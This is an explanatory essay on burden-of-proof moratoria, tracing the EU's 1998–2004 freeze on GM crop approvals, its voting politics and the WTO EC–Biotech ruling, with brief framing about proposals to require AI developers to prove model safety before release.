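# How burden-of-proof moratoria on new technologies have worked: the EU's freeze on GM crops and its lessons for AI

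## What it means to make developers prove safety first

A burden-of-proof moratorium keeps a new technology off the market until its developers have shown that it is safe. Governments have tried versions of this on several technologies, and the best-documented case is the European Union's freeze on approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops from 1998 to 2004. The freeze led to a trade dispute, and follow-up to that dispute was still on the World Trade Organization's agenda in 2026. Some lawmakers and researchers now want a similar rule for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), under which a company could not release a powerful model until it had shown that the model was safe.

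Any such rule has to settle who supplies the evidence, how much of it is enough, and who decides. Lawyers call the duty to supply the evidence the burden of proof, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. People often confuse these questions, and much of the dispute over GM crops is hard to follow without separating them.

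### One test result, two outcomes

Suppose a company invents a spray that keeps sliced apples from browning. A laboratory feeds the spray to 50 rats and keeps another 50 on plain feed. Four of the treated rats and two of the others develop liver damage. The difference could easily be chance, or it could be the first sign of a real harm, and the trial is too small to tell which.

The test on a hundred rats cannot show that the spray is harmful or that it is safe, so whether the apples are sold depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show harm before blocking sales, the apples go on sale. If the company must show safety before selling them, they stay in the warehouse.

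Both outcomes assume a fairly demanding standard of proof, and a lenient one can reverse them. If the law lets a regulator act on reasonable grounds for concern, two extra sick rats may be enough for a ban, even though the regulator bears the burden. If the law requires only that a company run one trial without a statistically clear sign of harm, the company has already met its burden and can sell. The legal scholar Sunstein wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that "everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that serious proposals require developers who bear the burden to prove safety up to some threshold short of absolute certainty, though the requirement is commonly misread.

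The remaining question is who decides whether the developer has proved enough. Toxicologists can estimate how likely the spray is to damage a human liver, but no experiment can settle whether that risk is worth taking for the sake of white apples. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) likewise assigns risk assessment to scientists and calls deciding what risk is acceptable an "eminently political" responsibility. A developer may therefore satisfy the scientists but fail to persuade the politicians, or never receive a ruling.

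The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. A company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has little reason to look for harm, and some reason not to. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) uses American chemicals law as an example. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, before Congress reformed it in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. By Sachs's account, it did so for five chemicals in thirty-five years. EU chemicals law instead requires anyone who makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical to submit basic toxicity data before selling it, under the slogan "No Data, No Market".

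The American record reflects more than the burden of proof, since the standard was also high and the courts were strict. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's ban on most uses of asbestos, in part because the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures. Sachs's broader point still holds. Regulators who have to decide on thin evidence will make mistakes, and the burden of proof determines which kind they mostly make. More harmful products reach the market when the government bears the burden, and more harmless ones are held back when developers bear it.

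### Approval requirements and freezes

Medicines are subject to a permanent version of the rule. The US drug statute (govinfo) bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. Federal regulations (eCFR) list "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe among the grounds for refusal. A company with a result like the apple spray's would therefore be refused, but it would know to run a bigger trial and apply again. The ban on unapproved drugs doesn't need to end, because each drug can win approval separately on its own evidence.

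Under a freeze on all approvals, by contrast, the authority stops ruling on applications, whatever they contain. Developers can still submit studies, but no evidence about a product, however strong, will get it to market. A freeze need not have any basis in law. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005) describes the European freeze on GM crops as a de facto moratorium, one that no law declared but in which the Commission approved no new GM crops or foods between 1998 and 2004.

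Some freezes come with a lifting condition, which defines when they end. It may be a date, a finished study, a new law or a given level of evidence. Developers can influence only some of these. A company can pay for a study, for example, but cannot pass a law. Strictly speaking, the burden of proof has an effect only if the freeze ends when developers produce adequate proof. A freeze that waits for new legislation may be justified, but better evidence from developers will not shorten it.

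The Commission's communication calls for authorities to keep a precautionary measure in place as long as the scientific data are inconclusive and society considers the risk too high to bear. The Commission tied the end of a measure to the progress of knowledge rather than to a fixed date, and it added that neither tight budgets nor political priorities should excuse long delays in getting results. Whether a risk is acceptable is a political judgment, so a developer facing such a measure cannot work out in advance how much evidence would end it.

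### The precautionary principle

Those who want developers to prove safety first usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Scholars commonly sort its many versions into weak and strong.

The standard example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries adopted, including the United States. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. The principle does not specify what governments should do, and it does not require developers to prove anything.

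Writers on the strong form usually cite a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The text, on the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) page, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof, a shift that only the strong form makes. Sachs, who defends the strong form, limited it to serious threats, arguing that bans and restrictions are too costly to use against trivial ones.

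A government can require developers to prove safety and still let them operate under restrictions while they gather the evidence. Sunstein sets out four versions of the precautionary principle, as distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the mildest, uncertainty must not stop governments from regulating. In another, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The other two require an activity's supporters to show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Until they do, one version prohibits the activity, while the other allows it if the operator uses the best available protective technology.

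In February 2000, in the middle of the GM freeze, the European Commission published its communication on the precautionary principle, which is guidance and changed no law. The Commission wrote that legislators had already reversed the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives by requiring approval before sale, so that the law treats such a product as hazardous until the business does the scientific work to show otherwise. For products that need no prior approval, consumers, citizens or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Regulators may move the burden onto a producer in a particular case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule. *The precautionary principle*, the EU's own summary of the document on EUR-Lex, says more bluntly that in most cases European consumers and their associations must show that a product is dangerous.

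The guidance on the standard of proof is looser. Authorities should not aim for zero risk, which the Commission said rarely exists, but they should take account of minority scientific views held by credible, reputable scientists. A regulator could follow both pieces of advice and still have no fixed standard for when a developer has proved enough.

Since 1990, EU law had required developers to get approval for each GM crop before releasing it into the environment, as the Pew Initiative recounts. Developers of GM crops, like those of medicines, therefore carried the burden of proof well before the freeze began. During the freeze, the EU stopped ruling on whether they had met it.

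Critics of the strong form make two main complaints. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Hathcock (2000), writing from a trade association for food supplement makers, called "proof of safety" for new foods an impossible demand. That criticism is fair when a law never states its standard, since a regulator can always ask for one more study, but it is much weaker when the law sets a threshold. Drug companies, for example, do win approvals. Sunstein made the more fundamental objection that precaution is "literally paralyzing", because bans carry risks too. GM crops may harm ecosystems, but keeping them out may mean more hunger or more pesticide, and a slow review of a good drug leaves patients untreated. Sachs replied that American law already applies strong precaution to new drugs without paralysis, but he conceded that the principle cannot govern every risk a society faces.

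Sunstein's argument is hard to answer if the principle is supposed to be a universal rule. It is weaker against a law that covers one class of products. Such a law may be wise or foolish depending on what harm it prevents and what is lost through delay, and only evidence can settle that. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, expects the principle to help little with AI because experts disagree so widely about AI's dangers and benefits. This objection is limited in much the same way. A burden of proof is meant for such cases because it determines what happens while experts disagree, but it cannot show that the result is worth the losses.

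### GM crops

A GM crop is a plant whose genetic material scientists have altered by methods that do not occur in mating or natural recombination. Farmers have bred plants selectively for thousands of years, but *The Prometheus Principle* (Applegate, 2001) explained that breeders no longer depend on two plants being able to mate, or on the luck of what their offspring inherit. The crops at the centre of the European dispute were mostly maize and soy altered to resist insects, tolerate herbicide, or both. Insect-resistant maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and so makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars when they eat the plant. Herbicide-tolerant soy and maize survive a weedkiller that would destroy an ordinary crop, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers adopted these crops quickly, and by 2004 GM varieties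 made up about 45% of the maize and 85% of the soybeans planted in the United States, according to the Pew Initiative.

Opponents of GM crops feared invasive weeds, pests that resist chemical control, a loss of genetic diversity, and new toxins or allergies. Applegate noted in 2001 that opposition was intense although GM crops had caused no serious injury. Supporters took this as a sign of safety, while opponents worried about harms that had not had time to appear. Regulation reflected this divide. The United States judged each product by its own characteristics, while the EU required special screening for everything made with the technology.

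### The European bodies and the WTO

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafts each decision to approve or refuse a GM crop, and committees of officials from the national governments vote on the draft. For much of this history, a draft that failed to win enough support in committee went to the Council, where ministers from those governments meet. The committees and the Council both vote by qualified majority, which gives larger countries more weight.

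Since 2002, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has reviewed the studies that developers submit and given an opinion on the risks. Before that, scientific committees advised the Commission. EFSA has no power to approve anything; the Commission and the national governments decide. The regulation that created EFSA also partially defines precaution, according to *Precautionary principle and reversal of the burden of proof*, from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

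Member governments agree on the rules of international trade through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its SPS Agreement sets the rules for food, plant and animal health measures. When one member accuses another of breaking WTO rules, a WTO panel hears the case, and a member that loses and does not comply may face trade retaliation.

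## 1990 to 2003: Europe approves GM crops, then stops

The EU froze approvals under a law that already made developers prove safety. That law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), rested on the concern that living organisms can reproduce, cross borders and do irreversible damage after release. National authorities could consent to a release only once satisfied that it would be safe for human health and the environment. The directive was specific about procedure but did not define "safe" any further.

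### An application under the 1990 directive

A seed company that wanted to sell an insect-resistant maize first had to test the plant in the field, with each larger release depending on good results from the last. It then sent a file to the authority of the country where the maize would first go on sale. The file had to describe the inserted genes and their stability, any toxic or allergenic effects, the chance of genes spreading to other plants, and the likely effects on insects other than the pest. The company also had to supply its own risk assessment, a monitoring plan, an emergency plan and a proposed label.

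The national authority had 90 days to reject the file or forward it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. Time spent waiting for more information from the company did not count towards the 90 days, so the company could still strengthen a weak file at this stage.

The Commission then circulated the file to the other governments' authorities, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If nobody objected, the first country gave written consent and the company could sell the maize throughout the EU. If an objection stood, the Commission had to draft a ruling and put it to the committee of national officials. The directive did not provide for a scientific committee, but the Commission had scientific advisers, and by 1998 its Scientific Committee on Plants was giving opinions on GM crops.

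If the officials backed the draft by a qualified majority, the Commission adopted it. If they did not, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council "without delay". This included votes recorded as "no opinion" because there was no qualified majority for or against. If ministers did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal, and the first country had to issue the consent.

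The fixed time limits add up to about eight months. However, the directive set no deadline for the Commission to put a draft before the committee, so a file could wait at that point for years without anyone missing a legal deadline.

### The approvals and what turned opinion

The procedure produced approvals for several years. A Canadian government *Chronology* of the dispute counts 18 GMOs authorised between 1994 and 1998, nine of them crop products. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology counts 14 GM plants approved before 1998, including 11 crops. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last crop approval to April 1998, and the Canadian document dates the last approval of any kind to that October. Another thirteen applications had favourable opinions from the Scientific Committee on Plants and were waiting for a decision.

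GM crops reached the European market in 1996, the same year scientists linked bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) to a fatal human brain disease. British authorities had insisted for years that people could not catch BSE from eating beef. According to the Pew Initiative, officials at first played down the link, then had to accept it and destroy 4.5 million cattle. Many of the same governmental and scientific authorities were now vouching for GM food. In a 2002 survey that the Pew Initiative cites, only 14% of Europeans trusted national governments to tell the truth about biotechnology, while 46% trusted environmental organisations. The survey came well after the freeze began, so it cannot show how much of that distrust existed at the start.

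The first large shipments of American GM soy arrived in Europe in the autumn of 1996. The EU had approved the variety that spring without requiring a label, and exporters had mixed it with ordinary soybeans. Because many processed foods contain soy, shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM variety. Their grievance had little to do with toxicology, and it helps explain why labelling was so prominent in governments' later demands.

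Bt176, an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, also carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, and critics feared that bacteria might pick up the gene. France sponsored the application for approval, but most other governments opposed it. The Council failed to settle the matter, so the Commission approved the maize in January 1997, as the directive required. Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it.

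They relied on the directive's safeguard clause, which let one EU country provisionally ban a product already approved for the whole EU if its government had "justifiable reasons" to see a risk. The EU then had three months to rule on the safeguard ban, but in practice the bans stayed in place. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to take Austria and the others to court soon, although the EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence behind the Austrian ban. By January 2004 six governments had used the clause nine times, according to a Commission summary published by Times Higher Education (2004). In every case the scientific committees found no new evidence that would justify overturning the approval.

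Protest spread quickly. At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, demonstrators pelted Dan Glickman, the US agriculture secretary, with grain. British supermarkets and food manufacturers began removing GM ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999. Green parties were gaining seats in parliaments and cabinets, and by 1999 both France and Germany had Green environment ministers. The Pew Initiative concludes that politicians found it hard to approve GM crops even when scientific reviews raised no safety concerns.

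The European Commission had meanwhile started to rewrite the law. It submitted its *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 90/220/EEC* (1998) in February of that year, months before approvals stopped. No government had yet made reform a condition for new approvals.

### The declarations of June 1999

In May 1999 the Greek deputy environment minister wrote to other ministers asking them to clear no new GM crops or seeds until they had revised the 1990 directive, as Coss (1999) reported in the newspaper *European Voice*. By the time environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 June, the Commission had put new applications on hold, after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a species of butterfly. A Commission spokesman told *The Independent* that the aim was to confirm current practice in a declaration "that there isn't and won't be a sufficient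 majority for new products".

The talks ran for 20 hours. France wanted a formal moratorium, but Britain objected that it would be illegal, and ministers rejected the idea, The Independent reported. They reached political agreement on revising the directive. Approvals would last at most ten years, authorities could take ethics into account, and labelling and traceability would become mandatory, according to *EU*, a report by the environmental news service edie. Traceability means that businesses keep records of where a GM product came from and where it went.

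Two groups of governments also issued declarations, which eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces in full. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg called on the Commission to propose complete rules on labelling and traceability, and said they would "take steps" to have all new approvals suspended until the EU adopted those rules.

Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden promised "a thoroughly precautionary approach". They intended not to authorise any GMO until it was shown to have "no adverse effect" on people's health or the environment. The Danish copy also lists Spain, but edie and the Canadian chronology do not.

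The German-backed text was the stricter of the two on the burden of proof, although it sounds milder and CNN Money (1999) presented its signatories as the governments that wanted to speed up a new law, in contrast to those demanding a suspension. It required developers to show that a product had no adverse effects, and no study can demonstrate a complete absence of them. Even so, it made approval depend on evidence about the product, whereas the declaration by France and its four allies made approval depend on whether the EU had passed a law.

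The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said the result would be "a de facto moratorium" but that "legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). He expected the revised law to take at least 18 months, and GMOs already on the market would stay there, according to The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods*.

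### Thirty votes and an unused power

The five governments that wanted a suspension had enough votes to stop any approval in committee or in the Council. In 1999 the 15 EU members shared 87 votes. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten each, and Spain had eight. Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal had five each, Austria and Sweden had four each, Denmark, Finland and Ireland had three each, and Luxembourg had two. A Commission proposal needed 62 votes to pass, so any group with at least 26 votes could block it.

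France and Italy had 20 votes between them, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of 30. All the other governments together had 57, five short of what they needed. Without Greece, the other four opponents would have had only 25 votes, one too few to block. But the governments behind the German-backed declaration were not eager to approve anything either.

Under the directive, the five governments could use their 30 votes to delay an approval by some months, but not to stop it. Suppose the Commission had put the seed company's maize to the committee in the autumn of 1999. The five governments would have withheld their votes, and the committee would have delivered no opinion. The Commission would then have sent its proposal to the Council, where the same governments would have blocked it again. After three months, the Commission would have had to approve the maize, as it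 had approved Bt176. A freeze could last for years only if the Commission also did not use its power to approve crops.

Soon after the Luxembourg meeting, BioWorld reported, the Commission stated that it had "a clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures set out in the directive" and that a general suspension was not a practical way forward. More than a dozen applications were pending. The environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, pointed out that some had come through countries now calling for a halt. According to *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, she wrote to ask whether those countries meant to withdraw their applications.

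Yet no approvals followed. The clearest evidence of how this happened comes from the later trade case against the freeze, in which a panel examined the applications one by one. According to InforMEA, a United Nations information portal on environmental treaties, the panel found that the five governments "and/or the European Commission" had prevented approvals through what they did or failed to do. Canada suggested during the case that the Commission might also have delayed a decision after the Council had failed to act, which the EU said would have been illegal. In the World Trade Organization's *European Communities* (2006), the panel saw no sign that any of the disputed applications had ever reached that point.

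The Commission's duty to decide never applied because files got stuck earlier. Governments could raise objections, and the Commission could hold back its draft from the committee because no deadline applied at that stage. Argentina cited fourteen passages in the panel's interim report about the Commission's knowledge that the five governments intended to block approvals and could do so. The Commission had an obvious reason not to call a vote it expected to lose, even though losing would have moved the file closer to approval under this directive.

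A single country could also hold up a product after the EU had cleared it. The panel found that France had withheld its written consent for such products despite "a clear legal obligation" to give it. In a separate case in March 2000, according to the Canadian chronology, the European Court of Justice held that France had no right in 1998 to suspend approval of three GM maize varieties that the EU had cleared.

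The panel concluded that a general moratorium had been in force between June 1999 and August 2003, according to the World Trade Organization's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The EU had told the panel that there was no moratorium and that applications had kept moving. Some evidence supported the EU. The United States conceded in USTR's *First Submission of the United States* (2004) that particular applications might advance "in fits and starts", and Canada's own account of one GM potato application fitted the EU's explanation as well as it fitted a freeze. But a few ambiguous cases do not explain why no application reached final approval in nearly five years.

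The Commission's reasons for holding back are open to interpretation. In June 1999 it was a caretaker body, having resigned that March over a report on fraud and mismanagement, and was poorly placed to overrule a dozen governments. That cannot explain the next four years, when a new Commission was in office. The Canadian chronology quotes a franker explanation given later by the Commission's spokeswoman, Pia Ahrenkilde. She said that the Commission saw no legal basis for the moratorium and that "It is a political problem."

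### A condition that no applicant could meet

*European Communities* (Howse and Horn 2009), a legal and economic analysis of the trade case, describes the freeze as a political decision to grant no more approvals until governments agreed on a more rigorous regulatory approach and put it in place. For companies awaiting approval, this was worse than a high standard of proof because the freeze would end only with new legislation.

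The thirteen applicants with a favourable opinion from the Scientific Committee on Plants had already met their burden of proof as far as the EU's scientific advisers were concerned. Another feeding trial, or three more years of field data on butterflies, would not have brought a labelling law any closer.

The best defence of the freeze is that the old tests were in doubt. The five governments asked for a tighter framework for risk assessment, with more attention to European ecosystems, and a favourable opinion is worth less if the assessment behind it is too narrow. Ministers had real grounds for wanting a broader assessment. The British environment minister told Parliament that the revised directive would require assessments to cover indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones (Hansard, 1999).

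But the condition governments wrote down was about labelling and traceability. If the quality of the evidence had been the obstacle, they could have told applicants which further studies they wanted and ruled on the results. Traceability does have a use in safety, since it makes a recall possible if harm turns up later. But according to the Canadian chronology, David Byrne, the EU's commissioner for health and consumer safety, said of the new rules, "This is not a public health issue; this is a consumer choice issue."

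Consumer choice is a respectable reason for a law, but no safety study can satisfy a demand for it. The freeze therefore kept products off the market without giving their developers any reason to produce better evidence of safety.

### New laws and new demands

The first of the new laws, Directive 2001/18, came in March 2001. It replaced the 1990 directive and added post-market monitoring, public information, and general requirements on labelling and traceability. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001) records that France and Italy abstained. Under the new directive, the Commission still had to adopt a proposal when the Council neither adopted nor opposed it, so it could end a deadlock in the Council.

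The Commission had hoped that agreement on this law would be enough to end the freeze, and Bjerregaard's successor, Margot Wallström, had indicated that it would be over by the end of 2000. That December, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*, she acknowledged that governments wanted to see further proposals before they would consider ending it. The Commission produced detailed labelling and traceability proposals in July 2001 and assured the United States that approvals would restart promptly.

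Approvals did not restart, and the list of demands grew. The additions included rules on who pays if a GM crop damages the environment (environmental liability) and measures to let farmers grow GM and non-GM crops near each other without unwanted mixing (coexistence). BioWorld reported that, at a meeting in Paris, the five original governments had already insisted on liability rules, labelling and traceability.

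The table follows the chronology from Canada, which was a party to the trade dispute and had an interest in making the EU look evasive. But the dates and demands are specific, and press reports confirm several of them. The votes are calculated from the weights given above.

| Date | Governments | What they wanted first | Votes out of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | Adoption of labelling and traceability rules | 30 |
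| October 2001 | Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | Labelling and traceability rules in operation | 41 |
| December 2002 | Denmark | A law on environmental liability for GM products | 3 |
| January 2003 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden | A law on coexistence, before any approval of seeds for planting | 53 |

Denmark raised its demand the same month ministers finally agreed on the labelling and traceability rules. Wallström said some governments would probably take every chance to "move the goal posts and find another obstacle". The January 2003 demand covered only seeds for planting, so it was narrower than a total freeze, but the governments behind it had more than twice the votes needed to block.

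When Directive 2001/18 took effect in October 2002, companies with pending applications had to submit updated files, which restarted the procedure. In March 2003 the Commission told ministers that 19 applications were under consideration, ten of them for cultivation, and that it expected no decision before the autumn (Times Higher Education, 2003). Several governments still refused to approve anything until the labelling and traceability rules became law.

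The European Parliament and the Council adopted those rules in September 2003, a few weeks after the WTO set up its panel. Regulation 1829/2003 created a new approval procedure for GM food and feed, with its own safety test, and extended labelling to products that no longer contain modified DNA, such as highly refined oil. Regulation 1830/2003 required businesses to keep records of the GMOs they handled and pass those records on. Together, the two regulations met the condition that France and its allies had set in their 1999 declaration.

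The Commission left coexistence arrangements to national governments, and in July 2003 it issued guidelines instead of the EU law that nine governments had demanded.

On 8 December 2003, after both regulations had been adopted, the Commission asked a committee of national officials to approve a GM sweet maize, Bt11, for use as food. The scientific assessment was complete, and the maize, if approved, would be subject to the new law's labelling and traceability requirements. The committee failed to reach a qualified majority. This time the Commission sent the proposal on to the Council, in January 2004. The Council had three months to act before the decision returned to the Commission, and the first new approval followed that May.

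## 2003 to 2006: the trade case against the freeze

In May 2003, while the EU was still finishing its labelling and traceability rules, the United States, Canada and Argentina filed complaints against the freeze at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The three grew about 80% of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). Egypt joined them but later withdrew, as Peel (2005) notes in *GMO Trade Wars*. Talks with the EU failed, and in August the WTO set up a single panel to hear all the complaints.

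Besides objecting to lost sales, the United States told the panel that the European example had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops and hold back research on them. The EU answered that it was defending every country's right to let GMOs onto the market only after carefully assessing the risks. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a paper for the UN's trade and development body, reports both arguments.

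The three complainants challenged the general freeze on approvals, the EU's handling of 27 individual applications that they said had stalled, and nine safeguard bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. They argued that the EU had stopped using its procedure for judging GM crops, and none of them challenged the approval law itself.

The freeze was awkward to challenge because nobody had written it down. Before the main arguments began, the EU asked the panel to rule that the complaints failed to identify any "specific measure", and protested that it could not prepare a meaningful defence. The panel went ahead with the case. The EU wanted it to take scientific advice. The United States opposed involving the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body for food standards, arguing that the safety of GM products was not at issue, according to the Congressional Research Service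 (2006). The panel still consulted six scientists, and it published its final report, more than a thousand pages long, in September 2006.

### What the SPS Agreement requires

The most important claims relied on the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement). "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health and "phytosanitary" to plant health. Most of the argument was about five of the agreement's provisions.

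| Provision | What a WTO member must do |
|---|---|
| Article 2.2 | Apply health measures only as far as necessary, on scientific principles, and drop them if there is not enough scientific evidence, unless Article 5.7 applies |
| Article 5.1 | Base each measure on a risk assessment appropriate to the circumstances |
| Article 5.7 | If the evidence is insufficient, a member may act provisionally on what it knows, but must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time |
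| Article 8 | Follow Annex C when running approval procedures |
| Annex C(1)(a) | Start and complete those procedures "without undue delay" |

The WTO's SPS Agreement allows a country to make a seed company prove that its maize is safe, but a country that refuses the maize needs a risk assessment that supports the refusal. Without one, it can rely on Article 5.7, which is the closest the agreement comes to allowing a burden-of-proof moratorium. Article 5.7 also requires the government to seek the missing evidence, for example by asking the company for a study. Precautionary slogans usually leave out this duty.

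The leading precedent, EC–Hormones, concerned an EU ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada challenged. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, held that the ban did not rest on a risk assessment. It allowed governments to act on a divergent scientific view as well as the mainstream one, and told panels to remember that responsible governments tend to be prudent when the damage could be irreversible. But it held that precaution could not excuse a breach of the agreement's specific rules. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against goods worth C$11.3 million. A government could thus keep a measure that had failed the scientific test if it was willing to accept retaliation against its exporters.

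### Why the freeze needed no risk assessment

The EU denied that there was a moratorium. It also argued that a practice with no formal or informal instrument behind it could not count as a measure under WTO law. Shortly before the interim ruling in February 2006, CORDIS reported, the Commission pointed to more than 30 GM foods and feeds approved for sale, some as recently as that January. Approvals in 2006 were weak evidence of what had happened before August 2003, and the panel rejected the EU's denial. It called the freeze general because the freeze applied to every pending application.

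The complainants dated the freeze from October 1998, but the panel dated it from the Luxembourg declarations of June 1999. The panel's end date, August 2003, is when the WTO set up the panel, and does not mean that approvals resumed then.

The complainants wanted the panel to treat the freeze as a health measure, because it would then have needed a risk assessment under Article 5.1, and the EU had no assessment that supported stopping all approvals. The panel declined. According to InforMEA's summary, it reasoned that the EU had made a procedural decision to delay its final rulings, which did not itself set or enforce a level of health protection. The freeze was therefore not an SPS measure, and Articles 2.2 and 5.1 did not apply. That finding defeated most of the charges against the freeze, including the American complaint that the EU had failed to publish it. But the approval procedures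 were covered by the SPS agreement, so the EU still had to run them without undue delay.

Several trade lawyers found this unconvincing. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a blog post written when the ruling was released, called the panel's report "politically savvy but legally ambivalent" and argued that any moratorium, declared or not, is a ban on imports. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance–Procedure Dichotomy*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, likewise argues that the EU had in effect banned the marketing of all biotech products and that the panel treated this as only a delay.

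The critics are right about the effect, since a company that could not sell its maize for four years gained nothing from its file technically still being open. But the panel's label fits what the governments said in 1999, when they promised to suspend approvals until new rules arrived and did not reject any particular crop. With that label, the panel also did not have to judge whether the EU had scientific grounds for a general ban. The EU would probably have lost under either label, because its own scientific committee had already backed many of the stalled products.

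### Can precaution or a pending law excuse delay?

No WTO ruling had yet interpreted "undue delay". The panel took it to mean an "unjustifiable loss of time", so the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, the panel accepted that an authority may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its requirements. An authority may therefore wait eight months for a missing toxicity study, but may not leave a complete application unexamined for that long.

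The panel considered two possible justifications for the general freeze. One was that the existing law was inadequate and governments were waiting for a better one. The panel answered that the EU had not yet adopted the labelling and traceability rules, so checking whether a product met them could not justify a delay. If the EU thought such requirements essential, it could have approved crops and made the requirements a condition of each approval.

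This answer is good on labelling but weaker on traceability. The new regulation required record-keeping by shippers, millers and food manufacturers further down the chain, and a condition in one seed company's approval would not easily have bound them. Still, that objection could justify waiting only for one particular law, not for the new ones that governments kept adding to the list.

The other possible justification was that the science was changing and called for caution. The panel agreed that an authority could take time to reach adequate confidence, but only within limits, because an unlimited right to wait would "swallow the discipline" that the deadline rule was meant to impose. It added that an authority can reach a decision even when the evidence is insufficient. The EU could have refused an application, approved it with conditions, or taken a provisional measure under Article 5.7.

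A refusal would at least have given a company reasons it could dispute or answer with a new study. But for governments that wanted to keep GM crops out, refusing seemed legally riskier than waiting. A refusal would have been a health measure subject to Article 5.1, and the EU's own assessments of many of the pending crops were favourable.

The panel found that the general freeze had caused undue delay, then examined the 27 individual applications and reached the same conclusion for 24 of them. In most of the 24, the EU had taken unjustifiably long over particular steps. A long wait was not enough by itself to prove undue delay. One application, for a GM potato, had been pending for more than seven years, yet the panel held that the complainants had not sufficiently established that the delay was undue. The burden of proof favoured the EU here, because a country that accuses another of breaking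 WTO rules has to prove it.

### Nine bans against the EU's own assessments

The panel classed the safeguard bans as SPS measures because governments had adopted them to protect health or the environment, and because the bans were substantive, keeping particular crops off particular markets. It therefore tested them against the scientific rules that it had found did not apply to the freeze.

All sides agreed that the EU's scientific committees had carried out proper risk assessments of the banned crops. The six governments had submitted their own studies and documents, but the panel held that none of these amounted to a risk assessment. That left only the EU's assessments, which had found the risk acceptable, so the bans could hardly be "based on" them.

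The EU cited EC–Hormones to argue that a government may follow a divergent scientific opinion. The panel replied that the divergent opinion had to be part of the risk assessment. A government might also be able to rely on uncertainties that the assessors had recorded, but the EU had not pointed to any in these assessments or explained why they would justify a ban.

Article 5.7 could still have covered the bans. The panel treated that article as a right in itself, not an exception to the other rules, so the complainants had to prove that the bans did not qualify. They did so by pointing to the EU's assessments and arguing that the evidence could not be insufficient if scientists had been able to assess the risk.

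The EU argued for a more flexible test, under which evidence could be enough to assess a risk but still too thin for a legislator who had chosen a high level of protection. The panel disagreed and held that the only question was whether the evidence was enough to assess the risk. Suppose Austria accepts that the EU has assessed a maize but thinks the assessment used too little data on alpine insects. On the EU's argument, Austria could ban the maize while it gathered the data. Under the panel's reading, Austria could not use Article 5.7 simply because it found the assessment imprecise, and would need its own risk assessment to support the ban.

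Oliva and Zarrilli worried that once one country had assessed a product, all others might lose the right to act provisionally, even if they had different ecosystems or less capacity to do their own research. The concern is reasonable, because a risk assessment can be poor. In 2008, in a later round of the hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient. The legal scholar Robert Howse and the economist Henrik Horn acknowledged in their study of the case that this reasoning weakens part of the panel's approach.

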